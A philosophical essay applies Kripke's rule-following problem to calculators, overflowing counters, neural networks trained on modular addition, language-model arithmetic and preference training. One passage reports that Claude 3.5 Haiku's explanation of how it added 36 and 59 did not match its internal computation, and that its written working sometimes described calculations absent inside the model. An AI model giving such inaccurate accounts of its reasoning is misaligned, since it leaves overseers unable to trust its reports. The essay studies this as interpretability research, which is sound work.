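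Pettit's later work gives a partial answer. His pigeon can believe of a particular door that it is triangular, but cannot think about triangularity in general. So one can grant a creature many particular beliefs without granting that it can think of a rule. The woman with the emails already has general concepts of an email and an answer. Pettit wants to explain how someone first comes to have a general intention that involves a concept like blue, and he can use examples and inclinations to do so. But if he says that inclinations supply the concept's content, he can no longer take all content for granted. The early account that Boghossian discusses allows creatures without rules to have beliefs, desires and intentions, and doesn't clearly separate particular contents from general ones. Boghossian's complaint is therefore stronger against that account than against the genealogy.

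### When a whole community is wrong

Even if shared responses determine which answers are right, a community may be able to share a wrong answer, depending on the kind of rule.

Suppose everybody in a community learns an addition table that says 8 + 7 = 16. Their sums agree, but many of them are wrong. They can discover the mistake without outside help because their practice includes several ways of reaching a sum, and these can conflict. If they put 8 counters with 7 counters, they will count 15. If the community had only the table and never counted anything, it would be less clear that its "+" meant addition at all. No check of this kind is possible for unreachable sums. There is still a fact about what two such numbers add up to, but the community's responses leave open whether its "+" stands for addition or for ⊞.

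Everyone can be wrong about a colour if something interferes with everyone's judgement, as it would if they saw coats only under sodium lamps. But a limitation that all speakers have always shared does not interfere in this way, because it helps to fix what their word means. Suppose nobody in a community has ever been able to tell red from green, and people use the single word "rell" for both. A visitor with typical human eyesight would see a difference that they miss, but she could not tell them that they were misusing "rell", because they had never used it to mark that difference. A whole community can be in error only if its members have a word for a property that they could recognise without the interference.

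A community can also be wrong about whether a sentence is grammatical. Most readers at first reject "The horse raced past the barn fell", which would be grammatical even if nobody had ever explained it to them. But they could hardly all be wrong that "the" comes before its noun in English, because this rule consists only in their accepting it. It resembles the statuses that Hindriks describes, such as being money, which depend on how people actually respond and not on how they would respond in better conditions.

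Grammar also has unreachable cases. "The mouse the cat caught escaped" is easy to understand. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" is much harder, but people can work it out by adding one clause at a time. Nobody could work out a sentence with 10¹⁰⁰ clauses nested like this. English speakers' responses therefore fit both a rule that allows unlimited nesting and a rule that allows only as much as somebody could eventually work out.

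It would not be absurd to say that nothing settles which of these is the rule of English. A linguist might prefer the rule without a limit because it is simpler, but no speaker would ever have to choose between them. It is much harder to accept that nothing settles whether we mean addition, a conclusion Kripke found intolerable. So response-dependence leaves the same gap in both cases, but the gap is a more serious objection to it as an account of addition.

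The doctrine is strongest for words that people learn from examples and that name features they can sense, such as colours, textures and simple shapes. An unseen object of this kind goes unjudged only because nobody is there to look at it, and causal contact limits which properties the word could name. When everyone makes a mistake, later observers can often discover what misled them. The doctrine is less secure for words like "game" and "tool", because people's verdicts depend on what they believe about purposes, and better viewing conditions may not bring them to agree. It is weakest for addition. Shared responses can explain why 28 is the wrong answer to 19 + 19, but something else has to extend the rule to sums that nobody could do, whether that is the simplicity of addition or a basic fact about what people intend.

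## Does a machine built to compute follow a rule?

Kripke rejected one reply to his sceptic, that a person means addition by being, or containing, a machine that embodies the addition function (1982, pp. 32–35). He explained his reasons more fully in lectures in 1984. The reply might seem to help because people's responses leave open what "+" stands for once the numbers are too large for anyone to add, whereas a machine's construction appears to fix what it would do with any two numbers, whether or not anybody enters them.

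### Why a machine cannot supply its own standard

In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) uses a transcript of one of those lectures to present the argument. In the lecture, Kripke speaks for himself and not for Wittgenstein. His target is functionalism, which explains mental states by the roles they play, as Pettit explains beliefs. Functionalists have often compared the mind to a computer program, since very different machines can run the same program. For example, a mechanical adder carries a 1 by turning a gear, while an electronic one sends a pulse.

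The word "machine" can refer to the program or to the device that runs it. A program is abstract, so it never breaks down or runs out of memory. But something has to make it true that a particular device is running that program and not another.

Any real device has limited memory, but addition requires very little. A device that receives two numbers one column at a time has to remember only whether to carry a 1, so it could add numbers of any length if it lasted long enough. It could not multiply them this way, because it would have to remember more and more as the numbers grew. But even a device that only adds eventually wears out. Burgess's counterpart to quaddition is *nultiplication*, which matches multiplication except for numbers too large for anyone ever to meet, where it gives 0. No output that anyone sees will show whether a device is multiplying or nultiplying.

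Kripke argues that whether a device has malfunctioned depends on which program one takes it to be running, so it is not a physical fact about the device in the way its weight is. This is his answer to the natural reply that the device would multiply if it didn't break down, and Burgess considers it the most crucial point in the lecture. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, explains that relative to an eccentric program, a machine with a stuck gear could be working perfectly and one whose gears all turned freely could be faulty. Melting is a fault in most wires, but one of Feser's readers pointed out that a fuse is designed to melt.

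We rarely notice this because we know who made our machines and what for. If an adding machine had just fallen from the sky, as Kripke puts it, we could not tell from its physical properties which of its outputs were mistakes. On his view, the designer's intentions determine which of a calculator's outputs are correct. That doesn't answer the sceptic, who will ask what makes it true that the designer intended addition.

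### Buechner, Stabler and the laws of nature

*Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner 2011) presents Kripke's argument as a charge of circularity. To know which function a machine computes, we have to idealise its behaviour by ignoring its breakdowns. But we can recognise a breakdown only if we already know which function the machine computes. So anyone who appeals to what the machine would have done without the breakdown is already assuming which function it computes, which is the point in dispute.

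Buechner's 2018 article *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* applies the argument to the usual definition of a computer as a physical machine that performs computations. He warns that we may never know just what computers are, and he takes this scepticism to be the strong kind, which leaves us no source of evidence. That seems too strong for machines whose makers we can ask. An engineer's testimony is good evidence of what a calculator computes, unless we also doubt what she means by her words, which is Kripke's original problem about people.

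Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a minor and natural elaboration of the standard account of computing avoids Kripke's criticisms without circularity. On the simplest version of that account, a device performs a computation if we can match its physical states to the computation's steps in the right order. This condition is far too easy to satisfy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, a rock warming in the morning sun passes through four temperatures. If we label them 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock counts as having done the same computation as a circuit that alternates between 0 and 1.

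The encyclopedia lists Stabler among those who also require the physical changes to be *lawful*. The circuit always switches from state 0 to state 1, but the rock may warm or cool from a given temperature, depending on the time of day. David Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* likewise develops an account that requires a system to meet a very strong constraint to count as running a given program.

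Laws of nature also cover sums that nobody enters, since they determine what a calculator would do if someone pressed the keys. But they don't identify the calculator's mistakes, because the laws of mechanics apply equally to a stuck gear and a free one. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that, on a causal account of computing, a computer programmed to compute one function that gives the wrong output has simply computed a different function. Kripke's objection that dispositions include mistakes therefore applies to machines too.

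### Can a machine's organisation set the standard?

Defenders of the *mechanistic* account, such as Gualtiero Piccinini, try to explain how a computer can make errors. They describe a computer as a system of organised parts, each with a function. If a part fails to perform its function and the output is wrong as a result, the machine has *miscomputed* rather than correctly computed something else.

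This suggests that a machine's organisation could reveal its standard even if nobody knew who had designed it. Several of Feser's readers replied in this way, and one said that we could certainly tell whether a calculator from an alien planet was adding or quadding. If an engineer opened up such a machine and found that ninety-nine of its hundred columns carried in the same way, she would reasonably conclude that the remaining column was broken.

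But the columns of a machine may differ by design. In a digital clock, the last digit of the minutes goes back to 0 after 9, the digit before it goes back to 0 after 5, and the hours start again after 23. An engineer who took the clock for an ordinary counter would find several faults in it even though it was working perfectly. To see that it has no faults, she has to know what its parts are for, which depends on what people make and use clocks for. In theories of biological function, natural selection is another source of functions, though not for clocks. Buechner objects, as Feser reports, that for any program selection might have given us, there is an alternative with equal survival value.

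Burgess asks how Kripke would answer a functionalist who appealed to David Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others. He compares this idea to cutting a diamond. A few feeble taps on a small part of the surface can split the stone along a natural plane, and that plane then shows which further taps would be right or wrong. Similarly, a machine's few outputs might be enough to select multiplication, because multiplication is a natural function and nultiplication is not. Burgess can respond to this suggestion only with an "incredulous stare".

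### A counter that overflows

Suppose a website stores its number of visits as a 32-bit signed integer, which uses 32 binary digits to represent any whole number from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. When the counter is at the highest number and somebody else visits the site, the processor adds 1 and the counter shows −2,147,483,648.

No part of the processor has failed. In binary, the old total is a 0 followed by thirty-one 1s. Adding 1 to it starts a carry that runs along the whole row and leaves a 1 followed by thirty-one 0s. In the usual notation for signed numbers, a 1 in the first place counts as −2,147,483,648. The processor has computed this function:

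W(x, y) = x + y, if the sum is from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1

W(x, y) = x + y − 2³², if the sum is larger

W(x, y) = x + y + 2³², if the sum is smaller

The numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock face. Java uses this function for its 32-bit integers, so the output is correct by Java's specification, but it is the wrong sum and makes no sense as a number of visits.

Like quaddition, W matches addition up to a limit and then departs from it. But W is not contrived, since clock arithmetic is about as simple as ordinary arithmetic. An appeal to naturalness would therefore not show that the processor was really adding and had made a mistake. The sceptic's point about finitude doesn't apply to W either, because there are only 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit numbers and somebody could enter any one of them.

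The result can even be read as the correct sum. If we treat the row as an *unsigned* number, which cannot be negative, a 1 followed by thirty-one 0s stands for 2,147,483,648. *Church's Thesis* (2016) explains that a computing machine works on strings of marks, and that we have to choose a notation before we can describe it as computing with numbers. Schweizer's *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time* gives a simpler example. A circuit for "or" outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0. If we swap the meanings of 0 and 1, the same circuit computes "and".

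Schweizer concludes that which computation a device performs depends on human observers, much as whether something is a table does. It may be an objective fact that something meets the criteria for being a table, but the criteria come from human practices. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) presents a similar view, that it is incoherent to speak of a computing system without reference to purposeful human activity. This goes too far if it means that observers decide everything, since they can choose how to read the digits a processor produces but not which digits it produces.

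### Which rule does the counter follow?

On Kripke's view, the answer depends on whose intentions we consider. The processor wrapped round as its designers intended, so for them nothing has gone wrong, but the website's owner wanted a count of visits, so for her the counter has malfunctioned. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, similarly argue that whether software can malfunction as other artefacts do depends on the level of abstraction at which we describe it.

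Functionalists who identify a computation with a device's causal organisation will say that the processor computed W correctly. Those who accept the mechanistic account can agree about the processor but add that the counter as a whole failed, because its function was to count visits.

A response-dependence theorist would ask which output competent people would judge correct in favourable conditions. The owner and a Java programmer give different answers, and they still disagree when both are rested and well informed. Pettit's method of looking for a hindrance doesn't help here, because they are judging the processor by different rules. The theorist therefore has to decide whose judgement counts. Buechner faces a similar question about which user may stipulate what a computer computes, and he leaves it open in his 2018 article.

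Hindriks's account of money and goals fits this case better than Pettit's account of colour. Java programmers accept a specification, and the output is correct Java because it meets that specification, just as a shot is a goal because it meets a rule that players accept. The owner can accept a different rule for her counter without contradicting the programmers. Response-dependence also works better for W than it did for addition, because competent people could work out what the specification requires for any pair of 32-bit numbers.

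### Is the machine guided by a rule?

Someone who says that a calculator follows the rule for addition may mean only that its outputs accord with the rule. They may mean that people hold it to the rule, for example by repairing it when it gives a wrong answer. Or they may mean that the rule guides the calculator. The processor in the website's counter acts in accord with W, and the owner holds the counter to addition, but neither fact shows that a rule guides the machine.

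Another of Schweizer's examples illustrates that computing something does not require guidance. A man carrying out a program by hand misunderstands an instruction and is about to take a wrong step, but through a slip of attention he takes the right one. Schweizer thinks that the man still carries out the computation. If so, the man acts in accord with the program at that step without following it.

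Unlike a cook reading a recipe, a computer does not interpret its instructions. The stored instruction to add is a pattern of voltages that switches on the adding circuit. This lack of interpretation alone doesn't distinguish the computer from a person, because Wittgenstein thought that people also act without interpretation when they apply their most basic rules. But the computer also seems to lack any grasp that its output might be a mistake.

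Wittgenstein wrote that if calculating looks to us like the action of a machine, the machine is "the human being doing the calculation". Durt, in *From Calculus to Language Game*, takes him to mean that we can regard people as machines if we consider only how rigidly they apply a rule and disregard the wider context. Elsewhere Wittgenstein advised us to see a mathematical proof as guiding us rather than compelling us, and suggested that we agree about where it leads partly because of our training.

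Durt also quotes Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker, who hold that a being follows a rule only within a complex practice whose members can justify what they do, notice and correct mistakes by reference to the rule, and teach the rule to others. Bennett and Hacker conclude that computers no more follow rules than planets comply with laws. The comparison is reasonable about guidance, but it leaves out that people hold computers to rules. We have a calculator repaired if it gives 5 for 68 + 57, whereas astronomers would look for an unknown body or revise their theory if a planet left its predicted orbit.

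Some machines can detect certain errors themselves. Many processors set a warning bit, the *overflow flag*, when the result of a signed addition is out of range, and a program can check the flag and stop the count. This resembles the limited control that Pettit finds in an air-conditioning system. But engineers decided when the flag is set, and the processor would set it in the same way even if everyone wanted the numbers to wrap round. On Pettit's view, to follow a rule the machine would have to be trying to get the sum right, which even his simple robot with beliefs does not do.

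Diane Proudfoot draws on Wittgenstein to set out what a machine would need to follow a rule. Natarajan, in *Does Content Effect in LLMs Point to Genuine Reasoning?*, reports three necessary conditions from Proudfoot's 2004 article. The machine must act in a social environment where some behaviour is labelled correct and some wrong. It must attach *normative weight* to what it does, so that it gives 5 as the square root of 25 because 5 is correct and not by luck. And it must have a history of *prescriptive training*, through examples, reward or punishment. Proudfoot contrasts a genuine rule-follower, who understands what she is doing, with a *quasi* rule-follower, who only behaves like one.

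An ordinary calculator arguably has a social environment, because the people who use it treat some of its outputs as wrong. But engineers built in its responses rather than training it, and it has no attitude to those responses that could give them normative weight. The training requirement is the most disputable of the three. If an engineer made an exact copy of a machine that met all Proudfoot's conditions, the copy would do everything the original did, including correcting itself. Under these conditions, though, it would not be following rules, because it was never trained. That is hard to accept if guidance depends on how a machine now controls what it does. Proudfoot does not rule out rule-following machines in principle, and she thinks the obstacles to building one that meets all three conditions are practical.

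## What rule has a trained network learned?

The engineers who built the processor in the website's counter decided how it should add, and anyone can check its output against their specification. The makers of a neural network instead choose examples and a method of fitting the network to them, and it ends up with a *learned rule*, a regularity that nobody wrote into it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that language models acquire this way as inscrutable even to the models' developers. The examples are finite, so they cannot determine which rule a network has learned, just as your past sums cannot determine whether you meant addition. But researchers can look inside a network, and might hope to find the kind of fact that Kripke's sceptic asked for.

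### Fitting a network to examples

A network has many adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and a fixed way of combining them with an input to give every possible answer a score. The output is usually the answer with the highest score. The weights start out random, so the first answers are no better than guesses. A training program then gives the network examples and measures how far its scores are from favouring the right answers, a quantity called the *loss*. The program works out whether raising or lowering each weight a little would reduce the loss, changes all the weights accordingly, and repeats this thousands of times.

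People wrote this program, but it contains only instructions for combining and adjusting weights. Given different examples, it would fit the same network to subtraction or to a table for quaddition. So reading the program doesn't reveal which rule the network has learned, and the finished weights are unlabeled numbers.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round at 113 as hours do at 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. They trained their main network on 30% of these, or about 3,831, and kept back the other 8,938.

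Now suppose that we fill in the missing answers however we like. Each of the 8,938 gaps can take any of 113 numbers, so the number of complete tables that agree with every training example is

113⁸⁹³⁸ ≈ 10¹⁸³⁵⁰

A network could get every training example right by computing any one of a set of tables that far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Only one of those tables is addition modulo 113.

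### A network that adds on a circle

The network soon got every training example right, while its accuracy on the other sums stayed low. At that stage it was computing one of the many other tables. The researchers kept training it on the same examples, and after about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

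The researchers did not need to look inside the network to find out which table it had learned, because they could try all 12,769 sums. The objection from finitude therefore does not apply here, just as it did not apply to the 32-bit counter. They looked inside to find out how the network produced its answers.

They found that it places the numbers round a circle and adds them by turning. On a dial with 113 equally spaced marks, 55 is about 175 degrees round from the top and 71 is about 226 degrees round. Turning through both angles makes about 401 degrees, which is a full turn and 41 degrees more, and mark 13 is at 41 degrees. The network gives each possible answer *c* a score that depends on

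cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between one number and the next. This is largest when *c* is the correct sum modulo 113. The numbers beside the correct one on the dial score almost as highly, but the network uses five dials at once, with the numbers in a different order on each. (On one of them, consecutive numbers are 14 marks apart.) Only the correct answer scores highly on all five.

Patterns inside a network can be by-products that have no effect on its answers, so the researchers tested this description by interfering with the network. The loss rose sharply when they removed the contribution of any one of the five dials from its output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five dials.

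The examples alone did not determine that the network would learn this method. Nanda and colleagues attribute the result to *weight decay*, a part of the training program that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than turning dials, so weight decay favours the dials once they work. Their networks never generalised on this task without weight decay or some similar pressure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, reports an explanation in which a memorising mechanism competes with a generalising one. This explanation correctly predicted that a network that generalises can lose that ability if researchers continue training it on too few examples.

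This resembles Lewis's proposal that the more natural function is the better candidate for what someone means, but simplicity has a different role here. Weight decay helps cause the network to add, but it doesn't explain why sums are the right answers. If the researchers had wanted an addition table with one arbitrary exception, the same pressure towards simplicity might have led the network to give the sum there too, which would have been a mistake.

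We also can't infer a network's method from the table. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two algorithms found in networks trained on modular addition: the "Clock", which is the method of turning dials, and the less familiar "Pizza". Networks using either algorithm give the same answers, just as a rule about equal sides and a rule about equal angles pick out the same triangles. If a child were unsure about a triangle, we could see whether she measured its sides or its angles. These networks don't check doubtful cases, so only their internal workings distinguish them.

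### How language models add

Language models learn to add as a by-product of learning to predict text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. They used *activation patching*, copying an internal value from a network's processing of one problem into its processing of another to see whether the answer changes.

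They concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or memorized answers. For 226 − 68, one unit (or *neuron*) becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180. Another may respond because the first number is even. Each slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit, and 158 ends up with the highest score. In the smaller Llama model, the researchers could assign 91% of the most important neurons to such heuristics. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29% from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same classification and cites evidence that removing a model's arithmetic neurons ruins its arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

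Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. They found that the models represent each number both by its size and by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle of 10, for example, gives the last digit. The models then appear to combine these positions by a version of the Clock algorithm. GPT-J could still add when the researchers replaced its internal representation of a number with their own mathematical reconstruction. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they allow that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

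The two descriptions are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic, but it could also be detecting one position on a circle of period 10. The descriptions differ on whether a wrong answer is a malfunction. If GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm, it fails to carry out that algorithm on the one-fifth of sums it gets wrong. If it has only a bag of heuristics, it produces wrong answers in the same way as right ones. Nikankin and colleagues found that problems the smaller Llama model got wrong had, on average, more relevant heuristics than those it got right, but these heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less support. The disagreement is a real example of Kripke's point that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on which program we take it to be running.

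A later experiment shows how much inspection can help to locate an error. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving round a circle of 12 months as one might expect. The same 28 neurons take part in the addition whether the question is about months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. For intervals of up to a year, the model got 82% of the questions about months right, and most of its errors were on questions that went past December.

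The researchers also copied the model's internal sum from questions about months into ordinary addition problems, to read it out as a number. Even for questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as which month is twenty months after October, the correct sum came out in 63% of cases. So the model had often found the right sum (30 in this example) but failed to convert it into the right month (June). An engineer could reasonably say that the adding step worked and the converting step failed, but only because she knows that the answer should be June. If people had wanted the model to do something else with 30, the same converting step might have been working properly.

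These models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so their error rates don't show what current systems can do. But telling a failed algorithm from a successful bag of heuristics is equally hard however often a model is right.

### When a model's explanation is wrong

We can ask a language model how it reached an answer, which we cannot do with a calculator. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with the computation inside the model. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses a kind of memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation was the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

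According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, and separately learned to do arithmetic through whatever adjustments improved its answers. On Wright's view, people's opinions about their intentions help to determine what they intend, so if a person sincerely gave the same explanation as the model, it would be good evidence of the rule they were trying to apply. The model's explanation is much weaker evidence, because the model would probably have given it whatever process had produced 95.

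People also misdescribe how they calculate. Someone might add 36 and 59 by adding 36 and 60 and taking away 1, then later explain the sum to a child by carrying. But she could also check her answer by carrying, and she would change it if the results differed, so her explanation has some control over what she says. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* suggests that Claude's written working does not always have this control over its answers. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64 inside the model as well as in its text. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that they could find no trace of. So we cannot tell from the wording alone whether a rule that a model states helps produce its answer.

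The learned rule for last digits also applies beyond explicit sums. The part of Claude 3.5 Haiku that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 also becomes active when the model predicts the year of a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year volume 36 appeared. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Testing the model only on sums would not have revealed this. But Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, so the model may sometimes depart from the pattern for reasons that nobody has found.

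### An evaluation based on Kripke's challenge

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue that Kripke's problem should change how researchers test language models. A model's success on its training data is compatible with many rules, just as a person's past use of "+" is, and adding a test set only makes the finite record longer. They also reject the idea that a model's dispositions settle the matter, since a sceptic can ask whether the model has a disposition to add or to quadd.

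They consider the reply that a community's practice makes one continuation correct. They say this helps less with a model than with a person because other people can go on correcting a speaker, while a test measures a model against a "frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". They add that a practice can determine which answers are correct without showing what ability produces them.

They therefore propose testing whether a model can form a general rule and apply it to new cases, and whether it can keep applying a rule to its own results. One experiment uses a problem in which a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to express her income as the formula (a − b − c)d, then apply its own formula to a problem about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each.

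Two versions of the model Qwen3 did about equally well when they solved 214 such problems directly. The larger got 91.6% right and the smaller got 90.2%. When they had to apply their own formulas, the larger got 86.9% right and the smaller got 72.0%. The larger version wrote the correct formula for 191 problems and applied it correctly to 181 of them, but to only 90 when the numbers were much larger.

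In another experiment, the researchers gave the models a procedure for adding column by column and asked them to write out every step. The larger Qwen3 correctly added five-digit numbers in 90 out of 100 sums, but wrote out the correct steps for only 24 of those 90. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39% of the sums right.

The researchers also trained models on sums up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6% right within that range, 13.6% with one or two more digits, and 2.3% with three or four more. A smaller model, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, got every longer sum wrong. When the researchers gave it information about which column each digit was in, it got 34.2% right with three or four extra digits. They conclude that adding such information extends the range over which a model adds correctly, but does not fix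 how it should go on after that.

Lucie-7B looks like a real case of quaddition, because it adds numbers up to a certain length and then does something else, but nobody would say that it was following a rule that required its wrong answers. People trained it to add, and by that standard it fails on long numbers. Its failures also do not show that it learned a different rule, since a person adding 35-digit numbers without paper would make mistakes too, and we would blame her memory. Barman and colleagues reply that memory limits should make performance decline gradually rather than collapse. That is a reasonable clue, but they admit that their tests do not fully separate failures to apply a rule from failures to represent long numbers.

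Their proposal is better as advice about testing than as an answer to Kripke. Asking a model to write a formula and then apply it gives the model more ways to fail than asking a single question, so passing is stronger evidence of an ability that will carry over to new problems. But even a model that passed all of these tests would have passed only finitely many, so the sceptic's argument would still apply. The failures of these ten models, none of which is among the most capable of 2026, therefore do not strengthen that argument.

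### Reliability and computer-checked proofs

Mathematicians may want to rely on proofs that a model writes, so they have a practical reason to care how it will apply its concepts in new cases. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that relying on a model in this way could never be enough for mathematical justification, however reliable the model is. Even if a future model had passed any test of reliability we like, its training would still have been finite, so it might have learned a concept that differs from ours in cases nobody has checked. For example, it might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof. Our confidence in the model would be like our confidence in the Miller–Rabin test, which can make it as probable as we like that a number is prime but does not prove it.

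One objection is that human mathematicians also learned from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows such differences between them to be rare and easy to correct. They add that language models are more like an alien intelligence and already fail in strange ways. Their argument therefore rests on evidence that these particular systems may well depart from our concepts, not on general scepticism.

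Their conclusion therefore depends on facts that could change. If we trust people because we have evidence that they go on alike, then similar evidence about a model should count too. That evidence could come from understanding how the model works rather than from its past success. Nanda and colleagues could explain why their network would give the right answer to a sum that was not in its training data, and a similar understanding of a larger model might rule out an exception on line 1,389. Nobody yet understands a whole language model that well, so Tanswell and Berg are right that reliability so far does not guarantee the next step.

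But mathematicians can often do without such a guarantee. In 2026, AI systems proved long-standing open problems, and many of the proofs came in a form that a computer can check. In a proof checker such as Lean, a small program called the *kernel* examines a formal proof and accepts only the steps that follow by the stated rules of logic. If a model used a deviant concept of addition on line 1,389, the kernel would reject that line.

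Tanswell and Berg anticipate this remedy and think it fails. They mainly discuss cases where a person or a model writes an ordinary proof and a language model translates it into the formal language. If the translation is wrong, the checker may approve a proof of some trivial statement, or one that adds an extra assumption. People could compare the translation with the original, but they are bad at staying alert for rare errors. Tanswell and Berg call this arrangement a "reverse centaur" because the machine does the thinking and the human only supports it.

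The objection is much weaker when people write or check the formal statement of the theorem themselves. They then have to make sure that the statement and its definitions mean what they intend, and that the proof uses no extra axioms, which the checker can list. They don't have to read the proof as carefully. Some risk remains, because in some fields the definitions are long and a subtle mistake in them could go unnoticed. But the risk no longer grows with the length of the proof, and it has little to do with what the model will do next time. Tanswell and Berg also point out that a proof may give people no understanding of why a theorem is true, and checking it doesn't change that.

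A proof that passes a checker is *in accord with* the rules of logic, whatever rule, if any, the model followed in writing it. Similarly, a chess player who has never heard of castling may make only legal moves, and an umpire can confirm that each move is legal without knowing what the player had in mind. The checker shows that one proof is correct, but not which rule the model has learned. The sceptic can also ask what makes it true that the checker's kernel is applying modus ponens and not some deviant rule. People answer this as they do for a calculator, by appealing to what the designers intended.

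### What the mechanism leaves open

With a full description of a network's mechanism, we could predict what the network will do with any input, including untried ones, and what it would do if we removed or repaired one of its parts. This seems to be what a dispositional theory needs, since we could then take the network's rule to be whatever it would do without interference.

The history of Nanda and colleagues' network shows why this is not enough. They found that the dials developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, well before accuracy on new sums improved. Late in this period the network contained both a working method of addition and a store of memorised answers, and it still got most new sums wrong. We could say that it had learned addition and the stored answers were interfering, or that it had memorised a table and the dials were interfering.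 We can work out from the mechanism what would happen if we removed either part, but not which part is the interference.

Weight decay later removed the stored answers. We call the network's earlier answers mistakes because the researchers wanted it to learn addition and had worked out the right answers in advance. The later change doesn't make the earlier answers mistakes, any more than taking up a new rule shows that a person was breaking it before.

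Nothing inside the trained network shows that it is adding. It receives 113 different signals rather than numerals, and the researchers decided which number each signal would stand for. They could have labelled the signals differently, for example with the remainders left when the powers of 4 are divided by 227. These remainders are 1, 4, 16, 64, 29 and so on, and there are 113 different ones before the sequence returns to 1. If they replace 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on as labels, the same network multiplies modulo 227, although its dials turn exactly as before. Where it used to add 1 and 3 to get 4, it now multiplies 4 by 64 to get 256, which leaves a remainder of 29.

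*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change in this network as one "from rote memorization to principled understanding". This is fair if understanding means having a compact method that covers new cases, but too generous if understanding a rule includes trying to get the answer right, which Pettit requires for following a rule. Neither the stored table nor the dials allow the network to suspect that one of its answers is wrong.

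Response-dependence accounts explain what makes an answer correct more successfully for trained networks than for human addition. Once it is clear that the network's task is to add, competent people's judgements in favourable conditions determine the correct answer to each of the 12,769 sums, because they can work out all of them. For a language model, the task is clear from how "+" is used by the people who wrote its training text and those who now ask it questions. The right answer to 36 + 59 was 95 before anyone knew about the two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it would still be 95 if those pathways had produced 85.

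## Does human correction make a trained system a follower of rules?

Companies train language models to predict text, and they also adjust the models to give more of the answers that human judges prefer. This adjustment doesn't by itself make a model a follower of rules, even though response-dependence accounts define the right answer as the one that competent people would judge right in favourable conditions. Correction can change how a system responds without giving it any idea that its earlier responses were mistakes, as food changed the responses of Pettit's pigeon. On Pettit's account, the important question is what the system can do with a correction, and language models that work as agents can do much more with one than the pigeon can.

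### How people's judgements get into a model

In training on human preferences, a model writes two answers to the same question and a person, the *grader*, picks the better one. Once the company has collected thousands of these choices, its engineers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score r. In the usual version, it predicts that a grader will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

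P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability is one half if the scores are equal and about 88% if A is two points ahead. A training program then has the language model answer new questions and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Engineers can also train a model on written principles. In one method, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle such as "be honest", and rewrites it. Engineers then train the model on the rewritten answers. The model may also replace the grader, using the same principles to choose between answers. Anthropic guides its models with a "constitution" of this kind, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026).

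Both methods face the problem of finite examples. Many ways of scoring answers fit the graders' choices, and many ways of answering fit the scores. Writing the principle down doesn't help much, because the model still has to apply the word "honest" to new cases, just as Wittgenstein's pupil had to apply "+2".

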